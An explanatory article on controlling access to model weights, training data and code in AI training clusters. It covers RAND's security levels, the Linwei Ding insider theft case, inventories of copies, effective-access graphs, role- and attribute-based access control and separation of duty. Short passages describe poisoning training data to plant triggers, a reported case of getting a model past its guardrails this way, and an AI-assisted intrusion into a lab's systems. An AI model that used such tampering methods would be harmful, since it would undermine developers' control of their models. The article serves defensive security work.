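# Controlling who can reach model weights and training data: roles, segmentation and access reviews in AI training infrastructure

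## What is protected in a training cluster, and from whom

A training cluster is a large group of networked computers on which an AI developer builds its models. At a frontier developer, a company working on the most capable models, the cluster contains thousands of specialized chips. Its many simultaneous users are researchers testing ideas, engineers maintaining the machines, and AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. Access control means deciding what each user may reach and enforcing that decision. Banks and hospitals do this too, but it is especially awkward for an AI developer because much of its research staff works every day with the files a thief would most want.

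Security engineers call anything that can hold access a principal. A principal can be a person, an AI agent or a service account, which is an identity that belongs to a piece of software such as a training job. On a training cluster, software does most of the reading and writing.

### One training run

When an organization trains a language model, a data team collects text, code and images, removes duplicates and junk, and puts the rest in a data store, a large bank of disks. The team writes the cleaning programs, which then run for days under service accounts that can read the raw material and write the finished set.

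Next, a researcher submits a job to the scheduler, the program that divides the cluster among jobs. The job consists of the training code and a configuration file naming the data, the model design and the number of chips. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) of a former Google engineer, this layer of software at Google organizes and prioritizes tasks and assigns them to the hardware. The running job usually acts under a service account too. If that account can read more than the researcher can, the researcher can get around the limit by writing a job that reads the restricted files.

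The computation runs on accelerators, chips suited to the arithmetic of machine learning, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A large model does not fit on one chip, so each accelerator holds a slice of the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and exchanges results with the others over a fast internal network. Hardly anyone needs to access the data inside the machines at this stage, but an administrator with full rights on a machine can often read its memory, including its slice of the weights.

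The training job periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, so that a machine failure loses hours of work rather than weeks. Many people have legitimate reasons to access these checkpoints. Evaluation teams load them for testing, other researchers continue training from them, and deployment engineers copy the last one to the servers that handle customer requests.

### The assets and the harms

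The weights are the most concentrated asset on the cluster. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American nonprofit research organization RAND, points out that they embody all the computing power, data and research that went into a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights pays only to run the model, not to train it, and can run it outside the developer's monitoring and restrictions.

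Training data is also worth protecting, though developers rarely have exclusive control of it because they often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers. Research code includes the training programs, the experiments and the tools around them. Algorithmic insights are the methods and design knowledge that developers use to build models, whether in code, in documents or in people's heads. The RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms have had roughly the same effect as tripling the available compute every year. Credentials, such as passwords, keys and login tokens, matter mainly because they give access to everything else. Experts consulted for the study judged that even an amateur could exploit exposed credentials.

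Theft is the most obvious of three risks to these assets, and it is hard to undo. In 2024, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

Tampering means changing data, code or weights so that the model misbehaves, perhaps only when it meets a particular trigger. The think tank IAPS argues in *AI Integrity* that tampering gets too little attention compared with theft, and describes a case from 2025. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. Pliny needed no account at DeepSeek, so no access rule on the cluster would have prevented this. An employee with write permission on a data store could attempt the same thing with much less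 guesswork.

Unauthorized use means running a model, or just the chips, for a purpose the developer has not approved, without moving any files. For example, an employee might query an unreleased model through an internal tool that has no filters and keeps no log.

Weights are easier to contain than insights, mainly because of their size. Frontier models take up terabytes. Copying one terabyte out over a 100-megabit-per-second line takes about 22 hours, which gives a security team time to notice. Over a 10-gigabit line it takes about 13 minutes, so size protects the weights only where the developer limits or monitors outbound traffic. RAND also observed that most people who use a model never need to read the whole file. They need its answers or measurements of it, which a developer can supply through an interface that resists copying. This is why RAND could advise developers to centralize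 all copies on a small number of monitored systems.

The design of a model is small enough for an engineer to memorize and carry out of the building. Many people need to know it, from the researchers improving the model to the engineers making it run faster. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some of the most valuable ideas in the field are also among the most compact. Participants in their workshop thought that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

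Stolen weights are immediately useful to anyone with the chips to run them. A stolen training method is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, but they can reuse it for successive generations of models. The two overlap somewhat, because the weights can reveal part of the design that produced them.

### Who you are and what you may do

A principal must pass two checks to reach an asset. Authentication establishes who the principal is, usually through a password, a second factor such as a hardware key, and a device that the company recognizes. Authorization determines what that principal may do. People often confuse the two, and a company that does so can spend heavily on authentication while still letting every employee read the checkpoint store.

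Authorization relies mostly on roles, segments and access reviews. A role is a named set of permissions given to everyone who does a certain job, and a permission is the right to perform one kind of operation on one resource. A segment is a part of the cluster separated from the rest by technical barriers in network, compute, storage or identity. An access review is a recurring check in which someone confirms or revokes each existing grant.

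If an attacker steals the password of an engineer who cleans training data and tricks the engineer into approving the second factor, authentication has failed and the attacker has the engineer's access to the cluster.

The engineer's role limits the attacker's direct access to reading and writing text files in the data store, with no permission on checkpoints. The attacker may then search the data-cleaning machines for broader access, such as a key that a colleague left in a script. If the network segment containing those machines has no route to the checkpoint store, the attacker can't use the key from there to reach the checkpoints.

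But perhaps the engineer helped with an evaluation project last spring, received read permission on the checkpoints and a login to the evaluation machines, and kept both when the project ended. The attacker can then use the stolen identity to reach the weights through access that the developer granted and that an access review in the summer would have revoked.

None of this keeps the attacker away from the training data, which the engineer needs for their current job. The attacker can copy or tamper with that data, and so could the engineer.

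### Five classes of attacker

The protection a cluster needs depends on who is trying to get in. RAND sorted attackers into five classes, which it calls operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), by the resources they can put into a single operation. It matched these classes with five security levels (SL1 to SL5).

| Attacker class | Typical attackers | Resources for one operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
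| OC1 | Amateurs and hobbyist hackers | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have far less money and skill but already have access | SL3 |
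| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups, in standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with access and infrastructure that took decades to build | SL5 |

The levels are cumulative. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart the matching class of attacker, or most of its operations. SL5 has a weaker definition, under which one could "plausibly" claim that the system thwarts most of the matching class's operations. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

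RAND's ranking is by budget, but it places insiders at level 3 with crime syndicates, even though a disgruntled researcher may spend nothing. It groups them because a robust defence against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. A developer at SL2 therefore has no real defence against its own staff. RAND makes the same point and calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

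The scale is based on expert judgment. RAND interviewed 32 specialists, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Even so, the scale is now in common use in the field. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, took its top level as the goal of a new standard for AI data centres. The Substack essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates, from outside the companies, that today's frontier companies are at roughly SL3. If that is right, they have only recently reached the first level that includes defence against insiders.

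### Theft by an insider: Linwei Ding

The best-documented insider case in the industry happened at Google. Linwei Ding joined the company in 2019 as a software engineer, writing software that made GPUs run efficiently in its data centres. According to the indictment, his job entitled him to confidential information about the hardware, the software platform that ran it, and the AI models that ran on the platform. Google required every device to identify itself before joining the corporate network and every employee to log in with two factors, and it limited access to sensitive material to staff whose duties related to it. Ding passed these checks because he logged in as himself and the material concerned his work.

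On 21 May 2022 he began copying text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his company laptop. He converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Google monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network, but prosecutors said this method helped him avoid immediate detection. The uploads continued until May 2023. The first indictment covered more than 500 files, and a second, which the US Department of Justice announced in February 2025, covered more than 1,000.

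The stolen secrets covered the design of Google's TPU and GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The department's description of them mentions no model weights, and a weights file of several terabytes would have been too large to copy out through Apple Notes.

Meanwhile Ding was discussing a post as chief technology officer with one Chinese company and founding another. While he was in China, he had someone else scan his badge at his American office. The reader authenticated only the badge, so the entry records showed him at work.

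Google discovered Ding's uploads in two steps. On 2 December 2023 he uploaded more files, this time to a different personal account, and Google noticed within days. He told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his own work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything, without mentioning the earlier uploads. On 29 December, Google's security staff learned from what The Wire China describes as a tip that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. Only after that did investigators search his network history and find the uploads of 2022 and 2023, the oldest of them nineteen months old. By then he had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing. Google had logged employees' file transfers throughout, so the delay came from reviewing the logs late.

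In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, as the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reported. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts. His reason, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* (2026), was that the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended, at the time of the thefts, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stand. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison, above the guideline range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* (2026). Ding is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities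 over trade secret theft* (2026).

At trial, Ding's defence said that many of the documents had been open to a wide range of Google employees and contractors, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The indictment had described the same secrets as restricted to a subset of staff with related duties. Both may be accurate, since a subset of Google's staff can still be a very large number of people. The jury did not accept the point as a defence to theft, but the defence may well have described the permissions fairly. If so, Ding was one of a great many people who could have done the same.

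## Finding every copy and everyone who can reach it

To find out how many of its people could do what Ding did, a developer has to list every place that holds a copy of the weights, data or code, and everyone who can reach each place. Listing the main checkpoint store and the people whose role lets them read it takes an afternoon. Most of the work is finding forgotten copies and people who were never meant to have access.

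### Where copies collect

In its 2024 study, RAND distinguished five environments where a developer has to protect a model: training, research, internal deployment, deployment through a public API (an interface that receives requests from customers' software), and on-premises deployment, where another organization runs the model. Searching each environment separately is a good way to find copies, because they accumulate differently in each.

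During training, the official copies of the weights go into a checkpoint store. A run that saves a 2-terabyte (TB) checkpoint every hour for 60 days produces 1,440 checkpoints, almost 3,000 TB in all, so engineers delete most of them. Later checkpoints may be nearly as capable as the finished model. Training software often writes a checkpoint first to the disks inside the machines that do the computing, because that is quicker, then moves it to the central store. Slices of the weights stay on these node-local disks until someone clears them or another job overwrites them. A backup system may also be copying the whole store to a different building.

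RAND used "research environment" to mean work on large trained models, such as fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialized set of data), but not research on small models. Researchers copy a checkpoint to a temporary directory to save time. Evaluation machines keep one in a cache, a local store of recently used files, so the next test starts faster. Fine-tuning produces a new set of weights that may be as valuable as the original. Compressed versions are easy to overlook. RAND points out that a model can still perform decently with only 4 bits per weight. If the 2 TB checkpoint uses 16 bits per weight, a 4-bit copy takes up 500 GB, and a search for exact duplicates will not find it.

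Internal and public deployment both put copies of the weights on every group of machines that answers requests, and some of those machines may be in a partner's cloud. When a model is deployed on another company's premises, the developer depends on that company's inventory to locate the copies.

Training data spreads further than weights do. One data set exists in raw, cleaned and model-ready versions, and researchers paste samples of it into notebooks and bug reports. Algorithmic insights are even harder to contain because they cannot be centralized, as RAND noted in 2026.

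Extra copies are dangerous because they tend to have weaker protection than the main one. According to RAND's 2024 study, the security team may not know about a research team's local copy, and nobody may remember a leftover checkpoint or a copy that a researcher meant to keep for a day. Other industries have had the same problem. Attackers got into Uber's user data through backups in a less secure, non-production environment. In 2023 Microsoft exposed 38 TB of confidential data, including backups of employees' workstations that contained passwords and keys, because an access token covered more data than intended.

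### Making the inventory

A workable procedure has five steps.

1. Collect existing records. The scheduler's logs show which jobs wrote checkpoints and where, and cloud bills show who is paying for unusually large storage.
2. Scan every disk and storage bucket (a named container for files in a cloud) for anything that looks like weights, including compressed and fine-tuned versions.
3. Go through the access log of the main store. Every account that read a whole checkpoint either loaded it into memory or made a copy, and someone has to find out which.
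4. Record the location, owner, purpose, sensitivity and deletion date of each copy.
5. Delete copies that nobody claims after a fair warning, then repeat the search on a schedule.

At SL2, RAND let a developer choose between regular searches like this and a mechanism that prevents improper copies. At SL3, it expected a few centrally managed locations, with perhaps one copy each for training, research and production, and no way for a researcher to simply make another. The inventory is still needed at SL3 to check that the mechanism works, but it should be much shorter.

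RAND's later *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) covers AI systems in general. Its controls for weights include a centralized inventory of production models, with rules for governance and access, and it advises keeping weights on secure servers and off local devices. The guide also covers hardware at the end of its life, and RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* calls for storing discarded equipment securely, recording who has had custody of it, and destroying it.

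The inventory control is useful, but applied literally it is too narrow for a training cluster. Most checkpoints on such a cluster never go into production, and the forgotten copies that worried RAND in 2024 were mostly checkpoints like these. The inventory should start when a run writes its first checkpoint.

### Labelling by sensitivity

Once a developer knows what it has, it can label each asset by the harm that misuse would do. Secrecy is only half of this, because some assets that are hardly secret would do great damage if someone altered them. A simple scheme might look like this:

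| Asset | Harm if someone copies it | Harm if someone alters it |
|---|---|---|
| Final frontier checkpoint, with its compressed and fine-tuned versions | Severe | Severe |
| Earlier checkpoints from the same run | Serious to severe | Severe while the run may restart from them |
| Training code and configuration files | Serious | Severe |
| Licensed data and users' conversations | Serious | Serious |
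| Raw text from the public web | Minor | Serious |
| Small models built with published methods | Minor | Minor |

The two columns are separate because data that isn't secret may still need protection from tampering. Anyone can download raw web text, for example, so a developer that labels only for secrecy may let much of the company write to the directory where it is stored. Any of those people could then alter the text to plant a trigger in the next model.

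Three rules keep the labels usable. A file made from other files takes the highest label among them until someone with authority lowers it. A credential takes the label of the most sensitive thing it opens, and a shared container takes that of the most sensitive thing it holds. RAND's baseline controls include restricting sensitive data by clearance level, which requires labeling the data first.

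### Effective access

The settings page of a checkpoint store usually lists roles and groups but few individuals, so finding the people with access requires following a chain from each person to their roles and what those roles can read. *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (2025) gives a minimal example from Amazon's cloud, in which Alice has the developer role, that role can read a certain bucket, and so Alice can read the bucket. Longer chains work the same way, and an attacker who starts with an account that has few privileges can move along them from role to role.

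The general method is to draw a graph in which every principal, group, role, service account and resource is a point. An arrow runs from one point to another if whoever controls the first can use the second, for example from a person to a group, from the group to a role, and from the role to a store. A principal's effective access is the set of all resources it can reach by following arrows. Following the arrows backwards from the checkpoint until no new points turn up finds everyone who can reach the weights. Each arrow into a resource also needs a label giving the operation it allows, because the people who can read a checkpoint and those who can overwrite it may be different.

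*TAC* (2023), a paper on detecting privilege escalation (using limited access to gain more), does the equivalent calculation by passing permissions along the chain from the other end. Each entity starts with its directly assigned permissions and then receives those of every entity with an enabled flow to it. In the paper's small example, only one group and two roles start with permissions. Five of the twelve possible flows are enabled, and through them both users and a service gain permissions too. An administrator who checked only direct assignments would wrongly conclude that neither user could do anything.

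The graph also has to allow for changes in permissions. *CloudLens* (2024) records access as triples of an identity, a permission and a target, and an identity that can assume a role gains all of that role's permissions. The paper adds a separate entry for identities that can create new triples. Someone who can do this counts as having access to the checkpoint even if they have no path to it now, because they could give themselves one.

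Four indirect routes to the weights are especially common on a training cluster. The simplest is a group inside another group. If the evaluation team belongs to a larger group that holds the reader role, each new member can read the weights from their first day, although nobody decided to give them access.

Cluster administrators can read model weights and training data without the reader role. Their rights usually give them access to a machine's memory, its disks and the credentials of the jobs running on it, and many administrators can also edit roles.

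A less obvious form of access is the right to start jobs under a service account, which lets a person read whatever the account can read. It also leaves little trace. If someone uses an evaluation account to copy a checkpoint, the log will record only that the account read the file, which it does every day.

Backup operators need to read a backup to restore it, unless it is encrypted and somebody else holds the key. In that case, the key holders need to be counted among the people with access. Experts told RAND that even well-defended organizations may have staff in operations or the legal department with "break glass" access, such as all the relevant encryption keys, for emergencies or compliance. This worried RAND because such access bypasses so many other defences, and some of these departments know little about technology and are easier to attack.

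### Twelve readers, a hundred people

Consider an invented lab with 400 technical staff in ten teams and one frontier checkpoint of 2 TB. Its reader role has twelve members. If a board member asked how many people could copy the weights, the lab would probably answer twelve. Following the arrows backwards gives a different answer:

| Route to the checkpoint | People |
|---|---|
| Reader role | 12 |
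| Cluster administrator rights | 25 |
| Right to start jobs under a service account that reads the store | 60 |
| Storage and backup operations | 18 |
| Subtotal | 115 |
| People counted twice | −15 |
| **Effective access** | **100** |

A quarter of the technical staff can reach the weights, more than eight times the official number. An outside attacker also has 100 accounts to target.

The breakdown is more useful than the total because it shows where a change would help. Halving the number of people in the reader role would cut off at most six people, and fewer if some of them also had another route. Removing the job-submission route would leave between 40 and 55 people with access, depending on how many of the 15 overlaps involve it. The lab is also least likely to have examined this route, because the permission belongs to software.

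The count of 100 is an estimate, and it may be too low because a graph drawn from recorded permissions omits access gained through passwords left in scripts or flaws in software. RAND cited a finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes on GitHub, the code-hosting service, contained unprotected secrets, such as passwords. The count may also be too high if some paths include a step that needs a second person's approval.

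### How many people is too many?

In May 2024, RAND urged frontier developers to adopt seven measures, including centralizing copies and reducing the number of authorized people (RAND, 2024). None was in wide use then, but RAND judged all seven feasible within a year. It followed up in August 2026 with *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), a set of 262 controls designed to be introduced over six to twelve months.

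For SL3, the 2024 study recommends that at most 100 people be able to run their own code on the weights, and only with a tight limit on how much output they can take away. At most 50 should work with the weights directly, on an isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to copy them.

In the invented lab, all 100 people can reach the file itself with no such limits, so the cap that applies is 20. The lab's official count of twelve is within that cap, but its effective count of 100 is five times the cap. Such a cap means very little unless the developer says which count it is using.

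RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls sharply, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND thought that more restrictive ways of working with the weights could ease much of the conflict between security and productivity. In the invented lab, many of the 100 people have access as a side effect of some other job and would lose nothing they use if it were removed, so the conflict may also be smaller than it looks.

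### OpenAI's shared repository

The same problem is even clearer with code, because a company may keep most of it in one place. Reuters reported in November 2026, in an article carried by NDTV, that OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, or monorepo. Five people familiar with the company's practices said that anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search through that much material.

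OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither all of its code nor critical details of its models, including the weights. Both accounts can be true, since a great many employees could have seen the monorepo while the most valuable things were mostly elsewhere. But OpenAI said only that "much" of its most sensitive work is separate, and any sensitive project still in the monorepo is open to everyone who can read the rest of it. Under the labelling rule for containers, a developer in this position has to treat the entire repository as sensitive or move such projects out.

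Outsiders can use an ordinary employee's access to reach internal systems. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July three of its researchers broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees with the help of an Anthropic model, and from there reached some of OpenAI's internal systems, including the monorepo. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps against similar attacks.

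According to the article, OpenAI is now putting substantial resources into the problem. One of Reuters's sources said that in August the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure. The article also covers the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a conference room.

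## Designing roles and permissions

Of the 100 people who can reach the hypothetical lab's checkpoint, 88 have access only as a side effect of some other permission. To avoid this, a lab has to work out in advance which jobs need which operations on which assets, and base its permissions on that.

Companies commonly grant access by role, an approach called role-based access control (RBAC). *Policy Description Language for Authorization using Logic-Based Programming* (2026) attributes RBAC's wide use to how naturally roles fit a company's structure.

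### The formal model

Ferraiolo and Kuhn set out role-based access control in *Role-Based Access Controls* (1992), written at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Industry at the time relied on discretionary control, under which a user who controls a file can let others use it. Ferraiolo and Kuhn objected that the organization often owns the data its employees work with, so its policy should bind everyone. A hospital can let a doctor prescribe medicine, for example, without letting the doctor pass that right to a nurse. On a training cluster with discretionary control, a researcher can copy a checkpoint to a personal directory and open the directory to the whole company.

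Their model has three rules:

1. A person can do something on the system only while acting in a role.
2. A person can act only in roles that the organization has authorized for them.
3. A person can carry out only the operations authorized for the role they are acting in.

A user therefore needs a role to get access, but an organization can add further conditions. In Ferraiolo and Kuhn's example, a trainee holds the supervisor role but is allowed to use only some of its operations.

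*Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) describes role-based access control using sets of users *U*, roles *R* and permissions *P*. The user assignment relation, *UA* ⊆ *U* × *R*, contains pairs that each assign one user to one role. The permission assignment relation, *PA* ⊆ *P* × *R*, contains pairs that each assign one permission to one role. A user can have many roles and a role can have many users, and the same is true of permissions and roles.

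The model also has sessions. A session belongs to one user, who switches on some or all of their roles in it. The permissions available in session *s* are

{ *p* : (*p*, *r*) ∈ *PA* for some role *r* active in *s* }

or everything attached to any role that is switched on. Suppose a researcher called Mira belongs to both the reinforcement learning role and the interpretability role. If she switches on only the second, she can study a model but can't change the training code, and neither can malware that takes over her session. The protection is limited, because the basic model lets users switch on any of their roles at will. A thief with Mira's password and second factor could do the same.

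Sandhu and colleagues also explain how a role differs from a group. On the Unix operating system, an administrator can easily list a group's members, but generally has to search every file on the system to find out what the group can do. In a proper role system, they suggest, it should be about equally easy to find out who holds a role and what the role can do, and only a few people should control either. The roles built into Kubernetes, software that runs jobs on many clusters, are worth checking against the same test.

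*Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) turned these ideas into a specification, which became an American industry standard in 2004, according to NIST's history of the subject. The proposal requires a system to list the users in a role and the roles of a user, but not the permissions of a role, because many well-accepted products couldn't list those. A lab could therefore buy software that met the core of the proposal and still be unable to find out which roles can read the checkpoint store.

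Roles can also inherit permissions from one another. In a hospital, the physician role might include all the permissions of the health-care provider role, plus others. Our invented lab could put the permissions that all researchers need in one basic role and build the specialist roles on top of it.

Role inheritance causes trouble when it follows the management chart. A research director placed above every team would inherit every team's access, including access to the checkpoints, although directors mostly read results. The director's account would then be the best one to steal. Sandhu and colleagues address this with private roles, whose permissions do not pass upwards. They give the example of test engineers who don't want the project supervisor to see unfinished work. The lab should put any permission on a frontier checkpoint in a private role.

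### What roles save

Suppose each of the lab's 400 technical staff needs 50 permissions. Granting them directly takes 400 × 50 = 20,000 entries. If the lab instead defines 20 roles with 50 permissions each and gives everyone two roles, it needs 20 × 50 = 1,000 entries to define the roles and 400 × 2 = 800 to assign them to staff, or 1,800 in total.

Roles continue to save work after the initial setup. A new employee needs two entries instead of 50. Each role has 40 members on average, so when a data store moves, an administrator edits one entry per role instead of 40. Sandhu and colleagues add that assigning people to roles takes less technical skill than assigning permissions to roles. A lab can let team administrators assign people to roles without letting them change what a role can do.

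But this comparison slightly overstates the saving from roles. If an employee's two roles have 50 permissions each and none in common, the employee holds 100 permissions but needs only 50. Across the lab, that would be 20,000 surplus grants. Least privilege, the principle that each principal holds only the permissions its present work needs, requires narrower roles and therefore more of them, which reduces the saving.

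### Separation of duty

Some permissions are much more dangerous together than apart. Someone who can alter the training data and also runs the safety tests could plant a trigger in a model and then make sure the tests miss it. Separation of duty is the rule that no one person may carry out every step of a sensitive process. In the standard example, from accounting, one employee requests a payment and another authorizes it.

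A static rule restricts which roles a person may hold. Ferraiolo and colleagues write it as a pair (role set, *n*), meaning that nobody may hold *n* or more roles from the set. The lab could adopt ({data, evaluation}, 2) so that nobody holds both roles, and similar rules to keep evaluation separate from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. A specialist team may be too small for such strict rules. Sandhu and colleagues suggest a looser version for software, in which someone may be a programmer on one project and a tester on another, but not both on the same project. The lab could likewise let a researcher train one model and evaluate a different one.

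Sandhu and colleagues point out that static separation rules fail if one person has two identities. This happens easily on a training cluster, because anyone who can start jobs under a service account has, in effect, a second identity. The lab should therefore check its separation rules against what each person can actually access as well as the list of roles.

A dynamic rule lets a person hold both roles but restricts how they use them. The 1992 and 2001 papers define this restriction differently. In Ferraiolo and Kuhn's 1992 version, the same employee may request some payments and authorize others, but may never authorize their own, so the system has to record who made each request. The 2001 proposal limits which roles can be active in a session. Code review needs the 1992 version, because under the 2001 rule alone an engineer could write a change to the training code in one session and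 approve it in the next.

### When roles multiply

Roles work well when one fact about a person, usually their job, determines what access they need. The lab has ten teams, four functions (say research, engineering, operations and management), three sensitivity levels and two regions with different legal requirements. If access depends on team, function, sensitivity level and region, there are 10 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 240 possible roles for 400 people, a problem security engineers call role explosion. Many of these roles would have one member or none, and a role with one member saves no work.

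The same facts amount to only 10 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 19 attribute values, which attribute-based access control (ABAC) uses directly. NIST's *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), written for US federal agencies, defines ABAC as a method in which a system grants or refuses each request by applying rules to the attributes of the requester, the attributes of the resource, and conditions such as time or location. In the guide's example, any nurse practitioner in the cardiology department can view the records of heart patients. Under this definition, a role is one of the requester's attributes.

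The lab might let a principal run a checkpoint if the principal has a research function, belongs to the team that owns the checkpoint, has clearance at least as high as the checkpoint's label, and is in the same region as the checkpoint. This one rule covers all ten teams. When a researcher changes teams, someone updates one field in the personnel record, and the researcher's access changes with it.

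Attribute-based access control (ABAC) can make it hard to review who can reach the weights. Kuhn, Coyne and Weil (2010), in *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control*, note that an analyst might have to run a large set of rules in exactly the order the system applies them to find out what one user can do. This can make it impossible to tell how much damage a person in a given job could do. NIST describes ABAC as potentially easy to set up but complex to manage. Roles, by contrast, can take many months to work out but are easy to check afterwards.

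ABAC also makes the personnel database part of the access control system. A clerk who can edit the team field can give someone access to a checkpoint without changing the permissions on the store. The graph of effective access should therefore include an arrow from the clerk to every resource whose rules use that field.

Combining roles with attribute rules keeps most of the benefit of both. Kuhn, Coyne and Weil describe three ways to do this. The first uses attributes to choose a person's role at the moment of the request. The second treats the role as one attribute among many, which loses much of the simplicity of RBAC. In the third, which suits a training cluster best, roles set the most that a person can do, and attribute rules can only take permissions away. Reviewers can then read each person's maximum permissions from the role list without running any rules.

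Combining roles with rules can reduce the number of entries needed to control access. For example, if access depends on ten yes-or-no attributes, using only roles or only rules could require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries. If four of those attributes rarely change and six change often, building roles from the four and rules from the six requires at most 2⁴ = 16 roles and 2⁶ = 64 rules.

In the lab, team and function change slowly, so they can define the roles. They give at most 40, and perhaps only the 20 assumed earlier if few teams have people in every function. Rules then cover the six combinations of sensitivity and region. This works only if the rules are the same for every role. If the lab makes exceptions for particular teams, the number of combinations to manage climbs back towards 240.

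### Roles against assets

Four operations are enough to describe access on a training cluster. Reading (R) an asset means obtaining its contents, and writing (W) means creating or changing them. Executing (X) means using the asset through a job or service without obtaining its contents, for example by running a model or searching a data set. Administering (A) means changing an asset's settings or deciding who has the other three permissions.

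Many systems let one permission include others, so that anyone who can run a model can also copy it. Keeping the four apart gives the lab something like this:

| Role | Pretraining data | Training code | Frontier checkpoints | Held-out tests | Machines and scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | R X | R W X | X | – | X |
| Reinforcement learning | – | R W X | X | – | X |
| Interpretability | X | R | X | – | X |
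| Evaluation | X | – | X | R W X | X |
| Data | R W X | – | – | – | X |
| Infrastructure | – | R W | – | – | X A |
| Access administrators | A | A | A | A | – |

Pretraining staff run the first and longest stage of training, on a very large body of text. Reinforcement learning staff train the model further by having it attempt tasks and rewarding good attempts. The code column includes those tasks and the programs that score them. Interpretability researchers study how a model works internally. Held-out tests are questions a lab keeps out of training so that it can measure the result.

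Nobody has standing permission to read or write the frontier checkpoints. This will annoy the pretraining team most, since they made the checkpoints. But the training job saves and reloads checkpoints under its own service account, and researchers can evaluate a model by running it. Someone sometimes needs to open a corrupted file, and the lab can grant them access for an afternoon.

The interpretability team has the best case for reading the weights, because it studies individual weights and the signals passing between them. The table gives it execute permission, which assumes that the team can run its own analysis code on the system that holds the weights. That code could copy any weight it can see, so execute permission is a restriction only if the system limits how much output leaves. RAND's caps for SL3 reflect this difference by allowing five times as many people to run code under such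 a limit as to copy the weights.

Evaluation staff need to know whether test questions have leaked into the training data. They can check by running a search job that reports matches, so they have execute permission for that job and don't need read access to the data. Pretraining and reinforcement learning staff have no access to the tests, because a model trained on the answers would score well without being any better. When they want to see what the model got wrong, the evaluation team can give them examples and retire those questions.

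The blank cell for infrastructure staff under checkpoints shows no access, but full rights on a machine often let them read the weights in its memory. The lab can withhold those rights while a frontier job is running, or it can count these staff as readers. If it does neither, the total of twelve would again be false.

The last row follows a practice that Sandhu and colleagues describe on mainframe computers. One role could use all the resources but not change permissions, while a security officer's role could change permissions but not use the resources. The lab should bar administrators from holding any other role so that they can't grant themselves access to the weights. They could still grant access to a friend, which approval rules should address.

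### Write access to training code

No person in the table can directly read or write a frontier checkpoint, but three roles can do both indirectly. Training code runs under a service account that can load the checkpoint and save a new version. Anyone who can change the code can add a line that sends a copy of the checkpoint elsewhere or alters the weights during training. The lab should therefore treat write access to training code as access to the model itself. The same applies to write access to configuration files, which specify what data a run uses and where it saves the result.

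The earlier count of 100 left out anyone who could edit a job's code and wait for a colleague to start it, so the true figure may be higher.

The lab can deal with this by separating permission to propose changes from permission to approve them. Pretraining, reinforcement learning and infrastructure staff may all propose changes, but a change joins the official code only after someone other than its author approves it, and the frontier service account runs only official code. RBAC alone can't express this rule because, as Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge, it isn't designed to control sequences of operations. *Policy Description Language for Authorization using Logic-Based Programming* describes a task-based model that can control them. In its example, a user may commit a change to a database only once the database has reached the prepared stage. Code-hosting software can similarly require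 approval before a change is merged.

Reviewing every experiment would slow research too much, because a researcher may try a dozen small changes in a day. Experiments on small models can run without review under an account that can't reach the frontier checkpoints. Review is then needed only for the few runs where a bad change could do severe harm.

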